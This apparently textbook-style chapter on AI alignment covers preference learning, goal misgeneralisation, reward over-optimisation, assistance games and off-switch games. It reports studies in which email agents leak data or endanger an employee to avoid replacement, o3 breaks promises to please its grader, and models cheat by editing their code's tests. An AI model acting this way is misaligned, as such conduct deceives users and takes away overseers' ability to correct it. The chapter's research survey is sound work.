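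Lang and colleagues studied a model of training on unlimited comparisons. They proved that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any policy that training wrongly chooses over a truly optimal one must show at least one of these two faults. The result also covers direct preference optimisation. A learner given exact information about what each rater sees and believes could avoid some of these errors, and in small experiments this helped in three cases out of four. But a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of ratings can reveal how the user would value the two cases separately.

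Developers can instead create tasks in which they know what happened. For GPT-5, OpenAI disabled tools or withheld information during training, then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish the task. The GPT-5 system card reports that, in a test with broken browsing tools, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Such training gives the assistant a reason to admit failures that a user would never have discovered, such as an invitation sent to the wrong person.

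### Earlier, present or later wishes

If an assistant has changed a person's opinions, full information wouldn't settle which opinions should count. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

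In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some users sent personal messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". These results don't show that the assistant caused the approval, and Sharma and colleagues note that people may simply like to defer. But if someone approves of a message when she reads it and regrets it after sending it, the rating system may record only her approval.

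*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant discovers that it could soothe her worries until she is happy to live on fast food.

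To see what each answer implies, suppose the assistant plans for a year and soothing Alice's worries takes a month. A month of healthy eating is worth 2 to Alice whether or not she is worried. The worried Alice values the month of soothing, and every month of fast food, at −5, while the Alice who no longer worries values each of these months at 3.

- **Her present wishes, month by month.** Healthy eating is worth 24 over the year. Soothing her is worth −5 + 11 × 3 = 28, so the assistant changes her mind.
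- **Her later wishes.** The Alice who no longer worries values the whole year at 36, including the month in which the assistant persuaded her. The incentive to influence her is even stronger, because her original objection doesn't count at all.
- **Her earlier wishes.** Fast food is now worth −60 over the year, so the assistant helps her eat well. But suppose her doctor tells her in June that she has recovered, and she wants to eat out with friends. The assistant still refuses, and if it could revive her old worries to keep her on the diet, it would have a reason to do so.

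Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback is closest to the second option, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. An assistant that follows a person's earlier wishes can also change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. The assistant motivates him to become a poet and keeps him at it because that is what he originally wanted.

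The assistant could plan less far ahead. In Alice's case, soothing her brings a net benefit only after more than eight months, so an assistant that planned six months ahead would not do it. But short planning has its own problems. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though users later lose trust in it, whereas one that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account.

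Forbidding all influence would protect Alice from manipulation, but it would also stop the assistant from teaching her to enjoy cooking if that would change what she likes to eat, even though she would be glad of the change both before and after. Carroll and colleagues suggest a less strict rule: the assistant may influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as having no assistant. This rule would allow the cooking lessons. But when those versions disagree strongly, the only policy it allows may be to do nothing.

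They compared eight such objectives and found that each could either reward unwelcome influence or make the assistant too cautious to be useful. We can't tell from the calculations which objective is right, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. For example, if Alice were healthy but irrationally afraid of most foods, soothing her worries could be good therapy. In the two-selves model, the designer had to decide whether the impulsive or the forward-looking self represented the person. Here the assistant can help create the self that later approves of it, so the designer also has to decide which changes are legitimate.

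Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. They also point out that their model cannot directly represent what a person thinks about being influenced. Alice expressed such a preference when she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests. Future models could let her judge changes in her own wishes as well as meals, but those judgments might change too.

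## Distribution shift: situations the evidence did not cover

Even if the woman's wishes never changed, her assistant would keep encountering situations its evidence did not cover. It may have learned from a year of her email and millions of other people's ratings, but next week she could ask for help with a funeral, give it access to her bank account or let her daughter use it. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those in which people use it.

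Average test results can hide the problem. Suppose an assistant misjudges 2% of ordinary requests and 50% of requests that involve a family emergency. If emergencies make up 1% of the test, its overall error rate on the test is about 2.5%. If a charity for bereaved families then adopts the same assistant and emergencies make up 40% of the requests, the error rate rises to about 21%.

### How an assistant reaches unfamiliar ground

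The simplest shift is a new kind of request. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had language models choose which of five ships to send on a trade route, under an invented charter of seven rules. The models read documents about all seven rules, then trained on worked examples of only five. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, learned those five reliably but followed the other two only 53% of the time. A version that had never read about the charter followed them 19% of the time. Models had the same difficulty with an everyday request in PairPref, where they applied one person's love of spicy food to a shared noodle order.

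An assistant can also gain new powers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on short conversations that showed good behaviour and the reasoning behind it. They then tested the models as email agents in a fictional company. Each agent read in the company's email that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. One model took harmful actions in 48% of tests and the other in 14%. The training conversations had involved no tools, and behaving well in them had never required a model to accept its own replacement.

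New populations are a third problem. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite a finding by Kearney and colleagues that the values Claude expresses vary significantly with the language of the prompt. A developer that tested an assistant only in English could therefore misjudge how it treats people who use other languages. Existing users also change over time, which may be why Meta's reward model did no better than guessing on comparisons from the three months after its training data ended.

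Finally, optimisation itself causes distribution shift. Training moves a model towards outputs with high scores, and the highest-scoring outputs may be unlike anything people judged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case, reported by Wahi, in which changing a prompt raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to mimic the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

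### Two goals that agree until the coin moves

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

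This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. A system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Unlike the boat that circled for points, the CoinRun agent had a correct reward function, which gave a reward only for getting the coin. But going right earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn.

An agent with the wrong goal can still look successful. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent used to measure how often an agent collects the coin in passing got the randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels. The trained agent got it in 59.1%, and this small advantage may have come from being better at staying alive rather than from seeking the coin.

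More varied training helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. An agent that had to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

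Developers may not know which goals they need to separate. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, though its training gave it no reason to favour colour over shape. An assistant could make a similar choice about the woman's mail. If every urgent message in its first year came from her manager, "answer urgent messages first" and "answer the manager first" would have earned the same ratings. The assistant's real priority might become clear only when her daughter's school sends an urgent message.

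This is the problem of the late replies with the roles reversed, because now the developer can't tell which goal explains the assistant's behaviour.

### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even when all its training labels are correct, an agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The feedback leaves this ambiguous because the two labels differ only when the engineer would be wrong.

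In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a version of this in OpenAI's model o3. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its beliefs about what the *grader* rewards guide its behaviour. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. The researchers studied four versions of o3 saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training.

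Højmark and colleagues trained pairs of copies of each version to hold opposite beliefs. One copy in each pair trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model couldn't simply imitate other AI systems. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

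They included a second party because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might reasonably conclude that users shared it. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{double} \mid \text{grader wants double, leadership single}) - P(\text{double} \mid \text{grader wants single, leadership double})$$

If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. The researchers averaged a version of this measure over three coding style choices and 14 sets of tasks. In every conflict that involved the grader, the gap in its favour grew between the early and late stages of training. The gap changed much less in conflicts between users, leadership and an invented European law.

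They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version, so it was not simply less honest. A safety test that the model took for an honesty test could therefore have rated the late version as more trustworthy. A second experiment, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

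Varied training worked in CoinRun because developers could move the coin away from the wall. They can't separate the grader from the reward in the same way, since the grader assigns the reward. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict can score as well as one that does what its developers intend, so the reward does not favour the second.

The measurement covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. In a check on three models trained to please a known party, the method mostly identified the right party, but in three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The method did better on two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests of their code, both from another organisation, Redwood Research.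 The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in one, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

More recent models also show signs of paying attention to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signatures of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

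### When the score rises and quality falls

CoinRun's reward was correct, but a reward model only estimates what people would prefer. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps raising the estimated reward after true quality has started to fall.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model produces them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, such as a confident tone. To complete the example, suppose the third answer scores 1 for tone and the others 0. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward. The table applies the usual formula for training with a penalty $\lambda$.

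| Penalty $\lambda$ | Average reward | Average true quality | Chance of the worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

Light training mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, so quality improves. Stronger training makes the rare third answer more likely. The reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

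Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. One method was *best-of-n*, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Its gold score followed

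$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a different formula.

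Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Penalizing drift from the starting model made training stop earlier on the same curve but did not produce better answers at a given distance from that model, though this result may depend on the training settings.

Later work has clarified how far developers can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that $M$ comparisons can support when the assistant may drift by at most $K$, measured as a divergence:

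$$\text{gain} \sim \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The logarithm comes from choosing the best answer from a limited set. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. Comparisons can identify good answers only among those they cover, so each further improvement requires far more data. The formula also implies that developers should let the drift $K$ grow roughly in line with $\log M$, since less drift wastes some of the data and more risks over-optimisation.

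Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted the peak scores closely, and the results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. For the smallest reward model they couldn't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, but either way the returns diminish quickly.

Quality can rise and then fall under optimisation, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which it could also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. A reward model's errors matter when they favour particular answers that optimisation can find, whereas overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation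 also persists in direct preference optimisation and in systems that only select among finished answers, so removing the separate reward model does not remove the problem.

### Whether trained values carry over

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they need the values they train to carry over to new ones. Training on one value can also change others, in ways that are hard to predict from the values' names. Arora and colleagues found that whichever value they trained, their models became more flattering and used more human-like language. Training on positive values also made the models handle unsafe requests more safely.

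Liu and colleagues tried to predict such side effects. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and trained four models separately on each of 49 of them. They then measured how each kind of training changed the models' choices in 11,188 dilemmas involving all 66. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05, so someone reading a list of values would have little idea how training on one would affect the rest. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value was a better predictor, but its correlation of 0.45 was still only about half of the highest achievable figure.

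Another approach is to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour before showing it examples. Developers can do this through *midtraining*, which trains a model on extra documents after its general training on text but before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues midtrained two copies of a small model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents gave affordability as the reason, and the other's gave support for America. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

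The same method worked on the email agents. When the models were trained on documents about their principles and then on conversations, harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. However, one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained on enough example conversations that included reasoning.

Baines and colleagues found that such gains can be fragile. They gave GLM-4.5-Air 190 million tokens of text about the charter for ships, then examples in which the ship the charter favoured was always the most profitable one. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about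 its values would not have revealed the change.

Two percent of the examples also made a large difference in CoinRun, where they helped the agent learn the right goal. In both cases, most of the training data fit two goals equally well, so the few examples that distinguished between the goals had a large effect. Background documents can guide a model while its examples are ambiguous, but a few careless examples may outweigh the documents.

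The effect of reading about the charter also depends on the training that follows. In another model, the reading raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often considered ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted it, before choosing the profitable ship anyway.

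OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a similar loss of effect. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, and another copy on documents about AI systems behaving badly. After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the two copies still differed on questions close to the documents. They behaved much alike in most conversation tests, and their average results as agents did not differ significantly. The documents were mostly stories about AI rather than explanations of principles, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training afterwards. Li and colleagues' models were trained on examples of good behaviour after the documents, which probably accounts for some of the difference in results.

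### Whether later learning corrects the error

An assistant that keeps learning could correct many of these mistakes. If a CoinRun agent continued training after the coin moved, running past it would earn nothing and the habit should weaken. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), language models were trained on questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, and the models learned to choose that position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the habit, though unevenly. This is a strong reason for optimism about everyday errors that users notice and can easily undo, such as a misplaced meeting.

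But correction requires useful feedback. A woman who changes careers on her assistant's advice may not learn for years whether the change was a mistake. Further training can also teach a reward-seeking model what a particular grader checks while leaving it reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this from an earlier study, in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

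Feedback comes too late to undo some errors. Suppose the assistant has learned from the woman's inbox that she deletes old messages, then gains access to her files and deletes the only copy of a contract. Her complaint may keep it from deleting another contract, but it won't restore this one. The most serious errors interfere with people's ability to correct the assistant. If an email agent prevents its own replacement, its developer may lose the chance to fix whatever led it to do so.

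A policy can also cut off the evidence that would correct it, as Composer did when its invalid tool calls removed its failures from the training data. This can happen without any cheating. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the woman hates settling disputes by phone. Suggesting a call costs her 2 if it is right and gains her 3 if it is wrong, so the expected value is

$$0.7 \times (-2) + 0.3 \times 3 = -0.5$$

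An assistant that considers only the current dispute will never suggest a call, so it will never find out that it was wrong. If it expected 50 more disputes, one trial would be well worth the risk, because it could stop after a bad reaction and would gain 3 in each later dispute after a good one. But experimenting is reasonable only when a bad result would do little harm. The assistant can suggest one phone call to see how she reacts, but it can't resign from her job on her behalf to find out whether she wanted to leave.

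## Asking, deferring and writing values down

An assistant can ask the woman whether she wants to leave her job, rather than resigning on her behalf to find out. It can also propose a step and let her stop it, or follow principles that people wrote before it saw her mailbox. Asking can bring out evidence that her behaviour didn't contain, and deferring limits the damage when that evidence misleads the assistant. Written principles cover matters that evidence about her can't settle.

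### A game with a shared goal

In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as though nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this picture with a game that researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which describes what the person wants and which only she knows at the start. Both players try to maximise

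$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the machine's actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate.

The machine's objective is always to increase the person's reward, so it doesn't adopt her wants as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee. Because they share the reward, both do better if the machine learns $\theta$. The robot therefore has a reason to ask what a button on the coffee machine does, and the person has a reason to show it where she keeps the spare coffee.

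A good teacher may even act against her immediate preference. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are then worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she wanted only the best result for that turn will conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

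People who know that a system is learning from them may therefore behave differently from people who are only doing the task. If the woman exaggerates a correction to make sure the assistant notices, and the assistant takes it at face value, the assistant will overcorrect.

To teach a machine, a person also needs some idea of what it has already learned. Li, Shi and colleagues point out in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that earlier models of teaching let the person read the robot's beliefs directly. In their model, she has to estimate those beliefs from what the robot does. If her choices are too random to distinguish one preference from another, the robot still fails to learn what she wants.

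### What one question is worth

The woman's late replies could equally well mean that she values responsiveness or that she feels pressured, and each explanation calls for different help. Suppose the wrong kind of help does her 10 units of harm and a question does 1, because it interrupts her evening.

If $p$ is the probability of the likelier explanation, $L$ the loss from helping wrongly and $c$ the cost of the question, guessing has an expected loss of $L(1-p)$. A truthful answer removes that loss, so asking pays when

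$$c < L(1-p)$$

The table shows the net gain from asking under different conditions.

| Confidence in the likelier explanation | Expected loss from guessing | Gain if she answers truthfully | Gain if her answer is right 80% of the time | Gain if a truthful answer settles ten evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 49 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | −1 | 19 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| 95% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 4 |

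If answers are truthful and only one evening is at stake, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. If the answer will be useful for ten evenings and the assistant would otherwise repeat the same guess, it should ask even when it is 95% sure. For a decision such as resigning, where her loss from a mistake might be 10,000, it should ask unless it is more than 99.99% sure.

A less reliable answer helps the assistant much less. If the assistant is 80% confident in its guess and the woman's answer is right 80% of the time, an answer that contradicts the guess only brings it to even odds. Neither answer can improve its decision, so the interruption is wasted. She might answer wrongly because her employer can read the conversation, or because she has never thought about why she replies. The 80% figure for her reliability is an assumption about how her words reflect what she wants,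 and the planner-reward theorems imply that the assistant can't learn it from her behaviour alone.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably teach an assistant to judge when a question is worth the interruption. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually scores one answer at a time, but the benefit of a question comes later in the conversation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discourages assistants from asking. Composer's reward had the opposite effect and led to needless questions. In an assistance game, the interruption and the better help that follows both count towards the same reward, so the machine has a reason to ask only when the improvement outweighs the interruption.

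When a preference had become uncertain, the models in Dey and colleagues' tests mostly acted on it instead of checking. More capable models also aren't consistently better at supporting people's control over their own decisions, which includes asking clarifying questions.

### A building assistant that learns from corrections

Earlier researchers had mostly tried assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Their shared score rises by 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes and falls by 1 for each mistake.

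A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. Its network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and the system uses these predictions to simulate possible moves before choosing one. With a simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 200 to 158.

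The simulated player had to resemble real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models of how they played. Models that chose nearly optimal actions, including one that approximated noisy rationality, predicted the recorded actions poorly and built much faster than people did. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. Training with models that combined imitation and planning produced the best assistants.

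Participants then built the same house alone and with different assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a model fine-tuned to imitate that expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

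The assistant could move, place blocks and break them, but it couldn't ask questions in words. Its success shows that a machine can act usefully while uncertain about a goal, but an everyday assistant needs more than that. The goal was also a complete, fixed blueprint, and the woman has no such plan for her working life.

For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant could then be rewarded for asking questions that help it later in the conversation. It would gain little by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would know the task. But the judge would work from a written description of the task, which could leave out things a real user cares about.

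### What an experiment on the user can reveal

A question helps only if the person can answer it, and people are often unaware of their own biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an assistant could detect a bias by watching a user or by interfering with her choices. The simulated users repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. The assistant sees the choices but not the results.

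Suppose an option works half the time, but a biased user also mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. To her it seems to work at a rate of

$$0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that no observer who sees only the choices can distinguish the two users, however long it watches. In their simulations, classifiers trained to do so were right half the time, no better than guessing. An observer that also saw the outcomes could tell the users apart, so an assistant with access to them may do better.

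In their model, a user with confirmation bias discounts more of an option's failures if they already believe in it. An assistant can expose this by making the option fail repeatedly, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user has given up. The two kinds of user became 90% separable (at 100%, their next choices would never overlap) after 16 rounds if the assistant forced them to keep trying the option, and after 27 if it interfered only when they chose the option themselves.

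Forcing failures doesn't expose every bias. It reveals nothing, for example, if a user always recognises failures but misses some successes at a fixed rate. Biechy and colleagues also consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real users, and they argue for a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They tested no people, and they point out that detecting a bias doesn't correct it.

A milder experiment might still be useful if the woman agreed to it. She could go a week without late notifications and then tell the assistant whether she missed them. Like the manager's leave, this would show what she does when the situation changes.

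### Leaving the final decision to the person

An assistant can ask a question and then ignore the answer, so it also matters whether it lets the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined when a machine would have its own reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

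A person who knows $U$ and never makes mistakes will allow the action only if it is good for her. Compared with the better of its other two choices, the robot's gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0) \ge 0$$

The robot gains from deferring whenever it thinks its action could turn out well or badly. The person's decision gives it information, just as her answer to a question would. A robot that understands this treats being switched off by her as evidence that its plan was bad, but would not draw that conclusion if lightning had cut the power.

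Suppose the assistant has written a message telling the woman's manager that she will stop answering at night. Sending it is worth 5 if that is what she wants and −10 if it isn't.

| Chance that she wants it sent | Send it immediately | Wait, if she never makes mistakes | Wait, if she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 4.25 | 4.75 | 4.23 |
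| 99% | 4.85 | 4.95 | 4.45 |

If the user never makes mistakes, waiting for her approval is always better than sending the message without it. But the advantage of waiting falls from 2 points when the assistant is 80% sure that sending is right to 0.1 when it is 99% sure, and even a small loss from delay would then outweigh it. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the assistant does better to send the message without her approval once it is about 95% sure. If it believes she is wrong 40% of the time, it will stop waiting once it is 75% sure.

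A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the machine uses its own model of people to decide whom to ignore. If a slightly wrong model has made it confident in the wrong reward function, then in the off-switch game it has the least reason to let a person stop it when they most need to.

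Making the robot permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers need to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. They also acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

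Later work has relaxed some of the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs it might hold and any pattern of human error, because the error patterns assumed in the original paper are typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, considered people with limited rationality and again found that a machine will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

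*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, and the machine learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. Its deference therefore doesn't have to come from uncertainty about the goal, and can continue once the machine is sure what the goal is. But this works only if the rewards teach deference in the situations where it matters. The email agents that took harmful actions to avoid replacement, for example, had learned good behaviour only in ordinary conversations.

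### What developers write down

A developer can instead instruct an assistant to accept correction regardless of what it believes about the user. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company announced that on 29 October 2026 it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

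The Spec also sets out a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the firmest rules can come only from the Spec. Users can explicitly override some of the other principles, and the context of a conversation alone can override the weakest defaults.

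| Matter | What OpenAI fixes in the Spec | What the model still has to learn from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whose instructions take priority, and that the model should follow their spirit as well as their letter | What she meant by this request |
| Honesty | Truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | The style in which she prefers to hear it |
| Point of view | An objective approach by default | Whether she has explicitly asked for a different one |
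| Memory | Notes don't override the details of a request or justify revealing private information | Which of her past preferences apply now |
| Oversight | Support for correction and shutdown | Nothing |

The rule about point of view addresses sycophancy. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not assume she wants this based on its guess about what she would like to hear. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should also make errors and risks visible and must not evade monitoring.

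The Spec also covers cases where a person's present wishes may conflict with their later ones. In one example, which Mowshowitz quotes, someone might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". So if the woman wants to answer her manager at eleven, the assistant may ask whether the reply could wait until morning. If she still wants to send it, the assistant should help her, even if it predicts from its notes that she will regret it.

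Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. People can check a model's behaviour more easily against a rule than against a description of character. But a rule may not cover an unfamiliar situation, and a model with a well-formed character might still act sensibly there.

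In both cases, the text affects behaviour only as far as training makes the model follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found gaps between the guidelines and the models' answers. For example, GPT-4.1 broke a guideline to be "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees. AI models judged the answers, so some of the measured gaps may be judging errors.

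### Who chooses the principles

The best argument for written principles is that collecting more feedback doesn't reduce some of its errors, such as users' approval of flattery or of work whose faults they can't see. A principle of honesty applies whether or not the user notices the problem. Written principles also include some of the normative assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour, so people can read them and object.

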